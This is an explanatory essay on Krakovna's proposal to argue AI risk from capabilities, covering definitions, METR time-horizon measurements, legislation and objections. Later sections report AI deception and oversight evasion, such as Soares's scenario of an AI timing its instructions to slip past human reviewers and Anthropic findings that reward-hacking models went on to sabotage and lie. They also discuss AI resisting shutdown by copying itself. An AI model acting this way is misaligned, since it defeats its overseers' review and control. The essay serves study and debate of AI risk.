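# Arguing AI risk from capabilities instead of "intelligence": Victoria Krakovna's 2023 proposal

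## What Krakovna proposed, and when the advice applies

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that people build AI systems more capable than themselves and then lose control of them, which could lead to human extinction. Researchers and critics have mostly discussed this risk in terms of intelligence. They speak of "superintelligence", AI that far exceeds humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

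Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety research scientist at DeepMind and a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, thinks that talking about "intelligence" hinders discussion of AI risk. She made the case on 11 August 2023 in "When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence", a short post on her blog, on the discussion site LessWrong and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum.

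Krakovna argues that people who fear a catastrophe fear losing control of highly capable systems, so they should name the capabilities. A capability is something a system can do under stated conditions, whatever process produces it. She would replace "superintelligence" with "super-competence" or "superhuman capabilities". She means general capabilities, which are useful across many tasks, such as long-term planning, modelling the world, scientific research, manipulation and deception. She also restated the usual two-part argument for catastrophic risk in these terms, and some readers replied that the new wording has its own problems.

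### The definitions behind the proposal

Krakovna pointed out that people who work on these risks already define general AI by what it can do. She cited two definitions.

One is PASTA, short for Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. Holden Karnofsky (2021) coined the name in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* for AI that can automate essentially all the human work that advances science and technology, whether it is a single system or a collection of them. An observer could check for it by going through the steps of a research project and asking which of them still need a person. Karnofsky chose the term partly to get rid of "unnecessary baggage" in the debate over artificial general intelligence, and he thought that something narrower than general intelligence could still transform the world. Krakovna is therefore slightly imprecise when she lists PASTA as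 a definition of general AI. This doesn't weaken her argument, because a group of specialised programs could meet Karnofsky's definition even if nobody would call any one of them intelligent.

The other definition comes from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who went through definitions of human intelligence by psychologists and other experts and looked for what they had in common. Their summary is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into a formula:

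$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $\pi$ is the agent: any rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. A program qualifies, and so does a person pushing buttons.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle, which responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. The goal sits inside the environment, because the environment fixes what earns reward.
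- $E$ is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of that environment in the sum. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.
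- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, a Greek upsilon, is the total, which Legg and Hutter call the universal intelligence of the agent.

Some weighting is unavoidable, since there are infinitely many environments and they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. This use of Occam's razor is the debatable part of their measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects it but welcomes the link between intelligence and performance in decision making.

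The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low on this measure, because it would collect a great deal of reward in the environment "chess" but very little anywhere else, and chess carries a small weight. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it would collect some reward in almost every environment. No program can compute $K$, and Legg and Veness (2011) conceded in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a usable test from the definition.

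Legg and Hutter offered this as a definition of *intelligence*, by which they meant performance. Reasoning, planning and learning count as things that help an agent perform well, and the formula places no condition on how the agent works internally. Krakovna's substitution therefore changes no claim about AI for a specialist who uses the word as Legg and Hutter do, but she is concerned with how everyone else understands it.

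### Five objections to the word

Krakovna listed five ways the word "intelligence" misleads, each in a sentence or two. She cited no surveys and based her advice on her own experience of conversations about AI risk. Other people's work provides some of the missing support but also complicates her case in places.

**Anthropomorphism.** Many people associate intelligence with being human, conscious or alive, or with having human-like emotions. A conversation about the danger of superintelligent machines may then be spent entirely on whether machines can feel anything. Krakovna holds that the danger requires none of these properties. Legg and Hutter similarly said that consciousness matters to their measure of intelligence only to the extent that it measurably affects performance.

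The word "intelligence" can also carry subtler human associations. On the Munk Debates podcast, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell debated whether the quest for "true AI" is an existential risk. Mitchell argued that a machine that burned up all the energy in the universe to finish a simple task would lack common sense that even humans have, so it would be a mistake to call its intelligence superhuman. Russell was talking about systems that can effectively pursue a wide variety of goals, good or bad. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates* concludes that they were using the same word for two different things. Even if Mitchell is right about the word, the machine would be just as dangerous.

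**Harmful associations.** Krakovna mentions only that the word "intelligence" has links with harmful beliefs and ideologies. Stephen Cave, a philosopher at Cambridge, describes those links in *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020). He argues that people have used the concept to justify rule by some groups over others. Aristotle held that those who possess reason should rule and that a person who lacks it is a slave by nature. European colonial powers revived the argument to defend conquest. Francis Galton, who invented the term "eugenics", tried to show that mental ability was hereditary and that it determined who succeeded in life. In the First World War, American psychologists gave intelligence tests to 1.75 million army recruits, and in 1923 one of the psychologists, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank "race groups". Brigham later admitted that the analysis was baseless, but by then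 it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws.

Cave thinks this history also feeds the fear of superintelligence. In a culture that has long treated cleverer people as natural masters, people will readily imagine that cleverer machines must enslave them. He adds that affluent white men, whose position this ideology has justified, have the most to lose if something more intelligent comes along, which would help explain why they are the loudest on the subject.

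The AI risk argument predicts that a more capable system could overpower people, which doesn't imply that it should rule them. But when a speaker says that more intelligent beings tend to dominate less intelligent ones, a listener who knows the history may think of Aristotle's view that the more intelligent should rule. Cave offers a hypothesis about where the fear of AI comes from, but a fear can be correct even if its origin is disreputable. Using the word "capability" makes it easier to separate the prediction from Aristotle's view, since few people think that being able to do something gives someone the right to do it.

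The word "capabilities" also has some troubling associations. By Cave's account, colonial powers treated their superior technology as part of the justification for conquest, and technology is a kind of capability. Cave does not want to abandon the word "intelligence", a suggestion he calls "quixotic", but he wants people to know the associations that word has.

**Moving goalposts.** When an AI system does something impressive, critics often reply that it lacks "true intelligence" or "real understanding". Krakovna's example is the "stochastic parrots" argument, named after a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. According to this argument, a language model strings words together using the statistics of its training text, without grasping what they mean. The writer Ted Chiang similarly likened ChatGPT to a blurry copy of the web and asked what use it was to anyone who still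 had the original. *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* replied that ChatGPT already had 100 million users, so plenty of people had found a use for it. We can know that without settling what ChatGPT understands.

Critics who move the goalposts sometimes argue in good faith. Legg and Hutter note that people considered memory and mental arithmetic hallmarks of intelligence until machines made both trivial, and that brute-force search turned out to be enough for much of chess. In each case, people learned that the feat required less than they had thought. Krakovna objects to applying this lesson to risk, where it does not help. Legg and Hutter's reply to the philosopher John Searle helps explain why. Searle imagined a man in a room who produces fluent Chinese by following rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding the language. Legg and Hutter replied that if the room performs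 identically either way, the man's lack of understanding has no practical consequence. A fraudulent email written in that room would be just as effective at stealing money whether or not the man understood it.

Krakovna suspects that "intelligence" makes people think of being very good at mathematics rather than politics, although political skill is closer to what would let a system overpower humans. Legg and Hutter's paper supports her suspicion, since its opening example of an intelligent person is a friend who got an A in calculus. So does a remark by the psychologist Ian Deary, quoted by Cave, that intelligence tests do not measure "social adroitness, leadership, charisma" and much else that people value.

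The association matters more now than it did in 2023, because AI has since solved famous open problems in mathematics. If a speaker cites one of these proofs as evidence of danger, a listener might naturally reply that nobody has ever taken over a country by proving theorems. Persuasion, deception or planning would be better examples. Mathematics is still a relevant capability where it speeds up other research, the kind of work PASTA would automate.

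**Abstraction.** Krakovna's last objection is that "intelligence" can become a mythical ideal that no actual system could meet, whereas "competence" leads people to ask how competent a system is, and at what. An essay from the investment firm Pebblebed rejects strong claims about AI safety, arguing that "intelligence" is not a technical term, so nobody can prove theorems about it or test for it. The essay is wrong about theorems, since Legg and Hutter defined intelligence with a formula and proved things with it, but its complaint about testing is fair. Julian Togelius (2023), an AI researcher, likewise finds talk of existential risk from AI less concrete than talk of nuclear war or pandemics.

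Ben Garfinkel, then a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, raised a version of this worry from inside the field. Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, summarise him as saying that most of the classic arguments often rely on "fuzzy, abstract concepts like optimisation power or general intelligence or goals", along with toy thought experiments. Garfinkel describes progress in a way much closer to what Krakovna recommends. He suggests taking a government list of the tasks that people do for pay and crossing off those that AI can do. Generality then becomes a matter of degree. By the time one system can do everything a person can, it may already be far better than people at most of those things, and many other highly competent systems will also exist. This is quite different from the older picture of a single mind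 that suddenly leaps ahead, but the difference is easy to miss when everyone talks about "intelligence".

But replacing the word "intelligence" would answer only part of Garfinkel's complaint. The argument would still use the terms "optimisation power" and "goals", and he also doubts the reasoning. For example, he questions instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own continued operation. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess could both use more computing power, and neither can make progress once someone switches it off. Garfinkel objects to inferring what people will build from what most *possible* designs would be like. Most possible combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include an open one, yet aeroplanes fly with their windows shut. This objection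 is equally strong whether the argument refers to "intelligence" or "capabilities".

Abstract terms can also hide a danger. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* warns that people who dismiss artificial general intelligence as hype may overlook systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else. Naming the dangerous area avoids this problem.

### Where the word stays

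Krakovna advises arguing from capabilities instead of "intelligence" in discussions of catastrophic risk, because a system could cause a catastrophe without any real understanding of the world. She does not ask anyone to give up the word altogether. People who build AI systems often want to reproduce some aspect of intelligence or give a system real understanding, and she thinks it useful to investigate how far they have succeeded.

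Mathematicians have since provided an example of a discussion on the other side of that line. In September 2026 Terence Tao (2026), in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including himself. According to Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*, it came a week after AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in the field. The medallists grant in their first sentence that language models can now solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. They object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that a flood of solutions could get in the way of that understanding.

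The medallists are mostly concerned with what mathematicians understand, and much less with whether the model understands its own proof. Even so, their declaration shows that a question can remain after everyone has agreed about capabilities. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, disagreed with the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He argued that what counts as mathematical understanding has always changed, and that it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does with some human proofs. Neither side disputes that the machines can solve the problems. They disagree about understanding, so replacing that word with "capability" would remove the subject of their argument.

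It is harder to tell whether the advice applies when someone asks about a system's understanding to judge how dangerous it is. A critic might say that a model that doesn't understand mathematics will fail on the next unfamiliar problem. That is a claim about what the model can do, which both sides can test. If the critic says the model lacks understanding even though it would do as well as one that understands on every problem anyone could set, the question may still interest philosophers, but it has no bearing on the risk.

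## Restating the risk argument in terms of capabilities

Krakovna divides the basic argument for catastrophic risk into two premises. The first is that the world is on track to develop generally capable AI systems within the next few decades. The second is that such systems are likely to outcompete or overpower humans. In conversation, people often combine both in one sentence, such as "AI will become more intelligent than us and take over."

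Nobody could check that sentence, because it leaves open what the AI would be better at, how much better, by when, and what would count as taking over. Replacing the word "intelligent" is the first of four steps towards a checkable version.

### Step 1: Replace the word or define it

The quickest way to restate the argument is to say that AI will become more *competent* than us. This avoids bringing up consciousness, but the speaker still has to say which tasks AI will be more competent at. "Competent" can also mean only "good enough", as in "a competent plumber". "Superhuman capabilities" conveys the level better, but pocket calculators have had superhuman arithmetic ability since the 1970s. Either phrase works when followed by a list of tasks, which for this argument might be long-term planning, scientific research, hacking and persuasion.

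In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger coined the term "prepotent" for an AI system whose deployment would transform the human habitat at least as much as humanity has, in a way that humanity could not stop. The term helps define "take over" by a system's effects, regardless of its motives. A swarm of fairly narrow machines would qualify if nobody could stop what they were doing to the atmosphere. But "prepotent AI would be unstoppable" is true by definition, so anyone making the risk argument still has to say which capabilities would make a system prepotent.

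One can also keep the word and define it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang combine the two approaches in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on how states should handle advanced AI. They set "AGI" aside as too vague and name three capabilities that matter for national security: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert virology and automated AI research. But they keep "superintelligence" and define it in much the usual way. They name individual capabilities where a government might have to respond to one of them, and use "superintelligence" only for a system that has nearly all of them.

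Definitions matter more when someone writes them into law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not passed, to outlaw something that does not exist yet. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), President Trump said the same week that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake".

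Sanders explained his bill to ban superintelligence in the usual terms of intelligence, asking whether anyone wants a superintelligence that becomes "smarter than human beings" (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The bill mostly refers to capabilities. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes its two definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems that outperform people at most kinds of cognitive work, and the second covers systems that could plan to destroy or disempower humanity and carry out the plan. The second definition is close to Critch and Krueger's approach.

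Small changes in such a definition have large effects. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains. Under that wording, a system only as good as people at many kinds of office work could have been illegal, but it would not meet the first definition in the bill as introduced. "Human performance" could also mean either an average person's performance or the best expert's.

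The bill would also ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) notes that the bill lists six and that a single one is enough. They include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, to get around restrictions and hack into computers, to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. These are all capabilities in Krakovna's sense, but the bill doesn't specify how strong most of them must be. A chatbot that fools one person once has arguably shown a capacity to deceive humans. Reason is hostile to the bill, but it has a good point. The sponsors' press release said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research, so the bill would seem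 to ban systems already in use.

The bill uses a different kind of criterion for its temporary pause on "advanced AI". Stan reports that the pause would apply to systems whose training took $10^{25}$ or more operations. An inspector can verify that number much more easily than a capacity to deceive, but it measures only the computation used in training, and developers keep finding ways to build more capable systems with the same amount.

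After this step, the example reads: "AI systems will become better than people at planning, research, hacking and persuasion, and people will be unable to stop them from transforming the world." This version is longer and less catchy, and it still doesn't include a date by which this will happen.

### Step 2: Show that the capabilities are coming

In 2023 Krakovna supported her first premise with the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, and with scaling laws, the regular improvement in models as developers increase their size, data and computing power. That evidence is now dated, and someone making the argument today can cite more direct measurements.

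The best known come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, the length of the tasks that a model completes half the time, as measured by how long they take skilled humans. METR's researchers timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model, they fitted a curve of its chance of success against the logarithm of the human time and found where the curve crossed 50%. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only a few minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour.

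In March 2025 the best model had a horizon of about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Growing from one hour to 27 takes $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ doublings, which over 20 months is one about every 4.2 months. If the horizon had doubled every 3.6 months throughout, it would have reached about 47 hours.

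A fitted trend need not run exactly through its first and last points, but METR also changed the tasks in between, which is another reason not to rely on this comparison. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added some tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. The 27-fold figure understates the progress if a new 20-hour task is harder for a model than an old 20-hour task would have been, and overstates it if the new task is easier.

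METR (2026) had warned about this when it revised the task set in January. It called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition" and said it could not compare growth rates between the old and new sets over the whole period, because it had not re-estimated the models from before 2023. It had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and estimated the rest. The results had become imprecise by March, when the leading model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

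The speed of growth is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every model's horizon is too long by that factor, but the ratio between two models' horizons, and therefore the doubling time, stays the same. This no longer holds if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people. ErnestScribbler could not test whether it did.

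Krakovna's premise is about *general* capabilities, for which the evidence is weaker than it is for software. Developers can train a model by trial and error where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but this is harder where success is hard to define. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone making the risk argument can therefore say with some confidence that AI is improving fast at software, but with less confidence that it is improving as fast at everything else.

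Skill at software is an important exception, though, because AI is made of software. Reason cites an estimate by METR that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because the company used AI in its research.

With these numbers, part of the first premise becomes a forecast: "By November 2027, public models will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 270 hours." This assumes that the horizon starts at 27 hours and keeps doubling every 3.6 months. If progress slowed to one doubling every seven months, the pace METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, the horizon would be only about 90 hours. METR could tell these two outcomes apart if it had enough tasks of that length.

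### Step 3: Explain why greater capability would win

Krakovna's second premise is that more generally capable entities are likely to dominate less generally capable ones. Her example is humans, who have driven other species to extinction. She grants that other animals may be more "intelligent" than humans in various ways, but she thinks the deciding factor was humans' more general capabilities, such as language and the ability to develop technology, which let them control and shape their environment.

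The example fits her wording better than "intelligence". Human brains reached about their present size well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed or built a city. In the meantime, people accumulated tools and knowledge, passed them on, and cooperated in larger groups. An unarmed person alone with a tiger is still in danger. If the analogy holds for AI, the capabilities to watch are inventing technology, sharing what one system has learned with others, and working together in large numbers. AI has an advantage in the last two because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model.

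People have wiped out animals without hating them. The first settlers of New Zealand ate the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a couple of centuries. The dodo died out largely because of the rats, pigs and other animals that sailors brought to Mauritius. An AI system could similarly do great harm while pursuing some other goal.

But general capability doesn't fully determine which species thrive or how much harm they do. Rats and cockroaches do very well in a world run by humans, and smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people even though a virus can't plan or use language. So "likely to dominate" is about as strong as the premise can be.

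The biggest difference is that the moa did not design the settlers. People choose which AI systems to train, can test them before release, and decide what they may access. This advantage shrinks if developers cannot tell what their systems can do, or if competition pushes them to release the systems anyway. The moa also had no allies with abilities comparable to the settlers'. Garfinkel expects many highly competent AI systems to exist at once, and some of them could help people contain the others.

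The settlers also didn't depend on the moa to keep them alive, whereas AI systems run on electricity and chips that people supply. A system that outperformed everyone at every cognitive task would still stop if someone cut off its electricity, unless it could prevent this, for instance by copying itself elsewhere or paying people to keep it running. Power, the ability to change the world as one wishes, depends on access and resources as well as capability.

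The second half of the example should include these conditions: "If AI systems had these capabilities, and could obtain computers, electricity and money without their developers' consent, people would be unable to stop them from transforming the world." This is a claim only about whether they *could* take over, not whether they would try.

### Step 4: State the level, the test and the conditions

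"Better than people" is still vague. *Levels of AGI*, by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023), offers a more exact way to describe capabilities. One of its principles, "focus on capabilities, not processes", amounts to Krakovna's advice. The paper rates systems on performance and on generality, which separates systems for a narrow set of tasks from those that handle a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

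| Level | Performance | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based systems |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold |

Morris and colleagues placed the ChatGPT of 2023 at level 1 for general systems and put no general system at a higher level. Rating performance and generality on separate scales is useful because the word "superhuman" alone conveys little. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, was already superhuman at that task, but nobody expected it to take over the world. Morris and colleagues also graded autonomy separately, because the same model poses different risks when it advises a person than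 when it acts alone.

The grid's 99th percentile is fairly clear for chess, where players have ratings, but much less clear for manipulation, and this weakness matters for the risk argument. The skilled adults used for comparison could be salespeople, politicians or professional fraudsters. Morris and colleagues did not list tasks that would settle such questions, so two people could agree on the definitions and still put the same system at different levels.

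Lewis (2026) raises a more general objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no good y-axis. On a thermometer, one more degree is always the same amount of extra heat, but no existing measure of AI has a unit like that. Percentiles don't, since moving from the 50th to the 90th may be much easier or much harder than from the 90th to the 99th. METR's hours don't either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

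I think Lewis's objection weakens claims about the pace of progress more than claims about danger. It is unclear what "AI became twice as capable this year" means, but a person can understand and test the claim "This model can help a novice make a dangerous virus" without a scale.

A different mistake is to treat a benchmark score as the capability itself. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons predicted from benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and a definite answer, while real work often has neither. Even if Naam's exact ratios are off, someone who hears "27 hours" and pictures an AI employee who can be left alone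 for three days is probably overestimating what the AI can do.

The success rate is also one of the conditions. A 50% chance per attempt is enough for a hacker who can try a thousand times and needs to get in only once, but it is far too low for a plan that fails the first time anyone notices. A system with a 99% chance of escaping notice each day would have less than a 3% chance of lasting a year ($0.99^{365} \approx 0.026$). Anyone who claims that a system has a capability should therefore say whether it gets to try again, as well as what tools, money and human help it has.

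"AI will become more intelligent than us and take over" might be restated as the following three claims. The dates and amounts in the second are only examples.

1. By November 2027, public AI models will complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 270 hours.
2. By the end of 2029, an AI system with 10,000 dollars and no human help will, in at least half of trials, keep a copy of itself running for a month on a large test network while professional defenders try to remove it.
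3. If a system could do the same on the open internet, and could also buy or persuade its way to electricity and hardware, governments acting together would be unable to shut it down.

METR or a similar organisation could check the first two. The third is harder to check because nobody should run the full experiment. But governments could rehearse a shutdown to find out how long it takes to identify the right data centres, who has the authority to switch them off, and what else would stop working.

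## Questions the new wording raises, and how to answer them

Krakovna's post received seven comments on LessWrong, including one of her own. None of the commenters rejected her advice outright, but they found that "capabilities" raises questions that "intelligence" does not. Anyone who adopts her wording will hear the same questions, and the quick answers don't always withstand scrutiny.

### "Why build an AI that is good at deception?"

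If a speaker lists planning, research, manipulation and deception as the dangerous capabilities, a listener may well ask why anyone would build a system that is good at deceiving people. Deception sounds like something a company could leave out.

Developers often reward a system for succeeding at a task and leave the method open. Deceiving people could help with many tasks, which is an example of instrumental convergence, so this kind of training might produce a skill at deception that nobody asked for. But explaining this means describing a general ability to find whatever works, and the commenter who raised the question thought "intelligence" was a better name for that than "capabilities".

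Other commenters suggested simpler answers. One would reply that several companies are openly trying to build AI that is good at *everything* and have exceeded almost everyone's expectations. Another added that the companies might not believe their own claims to be close, though their efforts suggest they do. This commenter also thought that even a small chance of success deserves some thought.

The point about companies is true and easy to grasp, but it doesn't explain why they couldn't build AI that is good at everything except deception. A well-informed listener will point out that companies do train their models to be honest. The appeal to a small chance is even weaker, since it would work equally well for any imaginable disaster.

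Krakovna agreed that people might think capabilities are uncorrelated and conclude that we can choose not to create the bad ones. She answered that deception is a side effect of making language models useful to people and good at modelling the world. For example, a model that helps pensioners recognise scams has to know how scams work and why people fall for them, which is most of what a scammer needs to know. The developer can train the model not to use this knowledge against anyone, but can't remove the knowledge without making the model worse at recognising scams.

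This explains why a useful model would be *able* to deceive people, but not why it would do so. It also allows for deception to appear later than usefulness. Early in 2024, Krakovna wrote that deception and manipulation seemed to be lagging a bit behind the models' usefulness for alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

She also doubted that the word "intelligence" would help. People who think developers can avoid building deceptive systems, such as the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, often reject instrumental convergence too, so they would object to either wording. She is probably right about experts who have already made up their minds, but a newcomer might still find it easier to believe that a "smart" system would learn to lie than that a "capable" one would.

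Another commenter thought games could help, since nobody would be surprised if an AI learned to use feints as part of being good at chess. Poker is a better example because players hide their cards, whereas chess players can see the whole board. Programs that learned poker by playing against themselves learned to bluff without being taught, because a player who never bluffs is easy to beat. Still, bluffing is within the rules of poker, and a program that bluffs at cards has no tendency to lie to its programmers.

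The remaining option is to train the deception out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that this is much harder than it sounds. He imagines an AI that sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it to drop any thought that looks like the start of a deception. Human operators review long instructions before the laboratory begins work, which causes delays.

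1. The AI notices that longer instructions bring longer delays. It estimates a chance of more than 1% that its next batch will lock up the laboratory for 200 years, so it treats the delays as a serious problem.
2. It tries to work out which instructions cause them. This comes close to thinking about how to avoid review, so the training against deception cuts the thought off.
3. Another part of the system, which deals with stuck thoughts, restates the problem as an abstract network of points and links. The AI uses the same format for strategy games, and nothing in it looks like deception.
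4. A search of the network finds a solution: send the instructions on a particular weekday, after a dozen or so much smaller requests. In practice, this slips them past the operators.

No single step is deceptive, and each is useful elsewhere. Soares concludes that the problem comes from a fact about the world, which is that deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goal. A system that is good at exploiting useful facts will tend to find that one too. A companion piece, *Truth and Advantage*, compares this to trying to keep an AI from learning that the Earth is round. Sooner or later the AI will compare the shadows in two cities and use trigonometry to work out the Earth's shape, and its trainers can't forbid trigonometry without ruining its other abilities.

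Soares calls his own story fanciful and unlikely, and doesn't claim the problem is impossible to solve. Developers could try to ensure that deception really isn't useful to the system, or understand the system well enough to notice when harmless habits of thought start to combine into deception. One person who replied to the essay suggested that an AI with a strong desire to be honest would use the same problem-solving ability to find and remove the misleading parts of its plans. But they didn't know how to reliably give an AI that desire.

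There is now some experimental evidence as well. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes work at Anthropic in which researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat its reward system and then trained it on real programming tasks. A model that learned to cheat could go on to deceive and sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. Strict instructions not to cheat made this worse. The experiment shows that bad behaviour can spread well beyond what the training rewarded, but because the researchers supplied the hints, it doesn't show that a model would have started cheating unaided.

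A speaker could therefore answer, "Nobody has to aim for it. Companies are building systems that are good at finding whatever works, and sometimes deceiving people works." This avoids the word "intelligence", but the first commenter was right that it brings back the idea. A list of capabilities describes what a system can do, but explaining why those capabilities come together requires some account of how the system works.

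### "Then build only the safe ones"

The same worry applies to the whole list. Krakovna grants that AI systems could attain planning, research and manipulation separately, but she expects these capabilities to develop together, for instance because they all improve as models get larger. Anyone who argues from capabilities has to defend this assumption, which is implicit in the word "intelligence".

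The usual argument for an intelligence explosion is that a machine more intelligent than its designers could design a still more intelligent one, and so on. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers noted that many people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that can be compared between humans and machines. He therefore restated the argument in terms of two specific capacities, which clarified what exactly needs defending.

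- $G$ is a *self-amplifying* capacity: systems with more of it can build systems with proportionately more of it again. Chalmers suggests programming ability.
- $H$ is a capacity that we care about, such as some particular kind of reasoning. It has to correlate with $G$, but only loosely: for any level of $H$, there must be some level of $G$ high enough to guarantee it.

Suppose people build a system with $\delta$ times their own level of $G$, where $\delta$ is greater than 1. Because $G$ is self-amplifying, that system can build one with at least $\delta$ times as much again. After $n$ generations,

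$$G(\text{AI}_n) \geq \delta^n \, G(\text{humans})$$

If each generation is 10% better than the last, the 49th will exceed 100 times the human level. If each is twice as good as the last, the seventh will. $H$ then rises too, though it may lag far behind.

The argument fails if returns diminish fast enough. Chalmers considers a case where an improvement of 10% leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. The total improvement would level off at about 21%. A disaster could also interrupt the process, or people could decide to stop it. Chalmers was inclined to think such interruptions were the most serious obstacle.

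This version makes clear which evidence a speaker needs. The finding that AI is speeding up AI research bears on $G$ but not directly on $H$. Capacities that go together in humans may not do so in machines, and Chalmers insists that one has to ask separately whether each capacity, such as doing science, creating weapons or taking over the world, correlates with $G$.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in April 2026) measures how evenly language models develop. It rates 16,108 test questions on 18 scales, including logical reasoning, modelling other minds and knowledge of the natural sciences. A question's level on each scale, from 0 to 5 or more, shows how much of that ability it demands. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, the same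 threshold METR uses for time horizons.

Measuring ability this way avoids the common mistake of treating a test score as an ability. One model got 62% of the science questions right and had an ability of 4.3. Adding many more copies of the hardest questions would push its percentage below 40 but leave its ability at 4.3. Zhou and colleagues complain that AI researchers often use "ability" for mere performance on a test, and that safety evaluators use "capability" the same way. So "capability", the word Krakovna prefers, is also ambiguous, even among specialists.

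The large models among the 15 had more knowledge, but small models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model could reason well with less. This suggests that developers can separate some capabilities. For example, a company might build a system that reasons well but has little knowledge of viruses.

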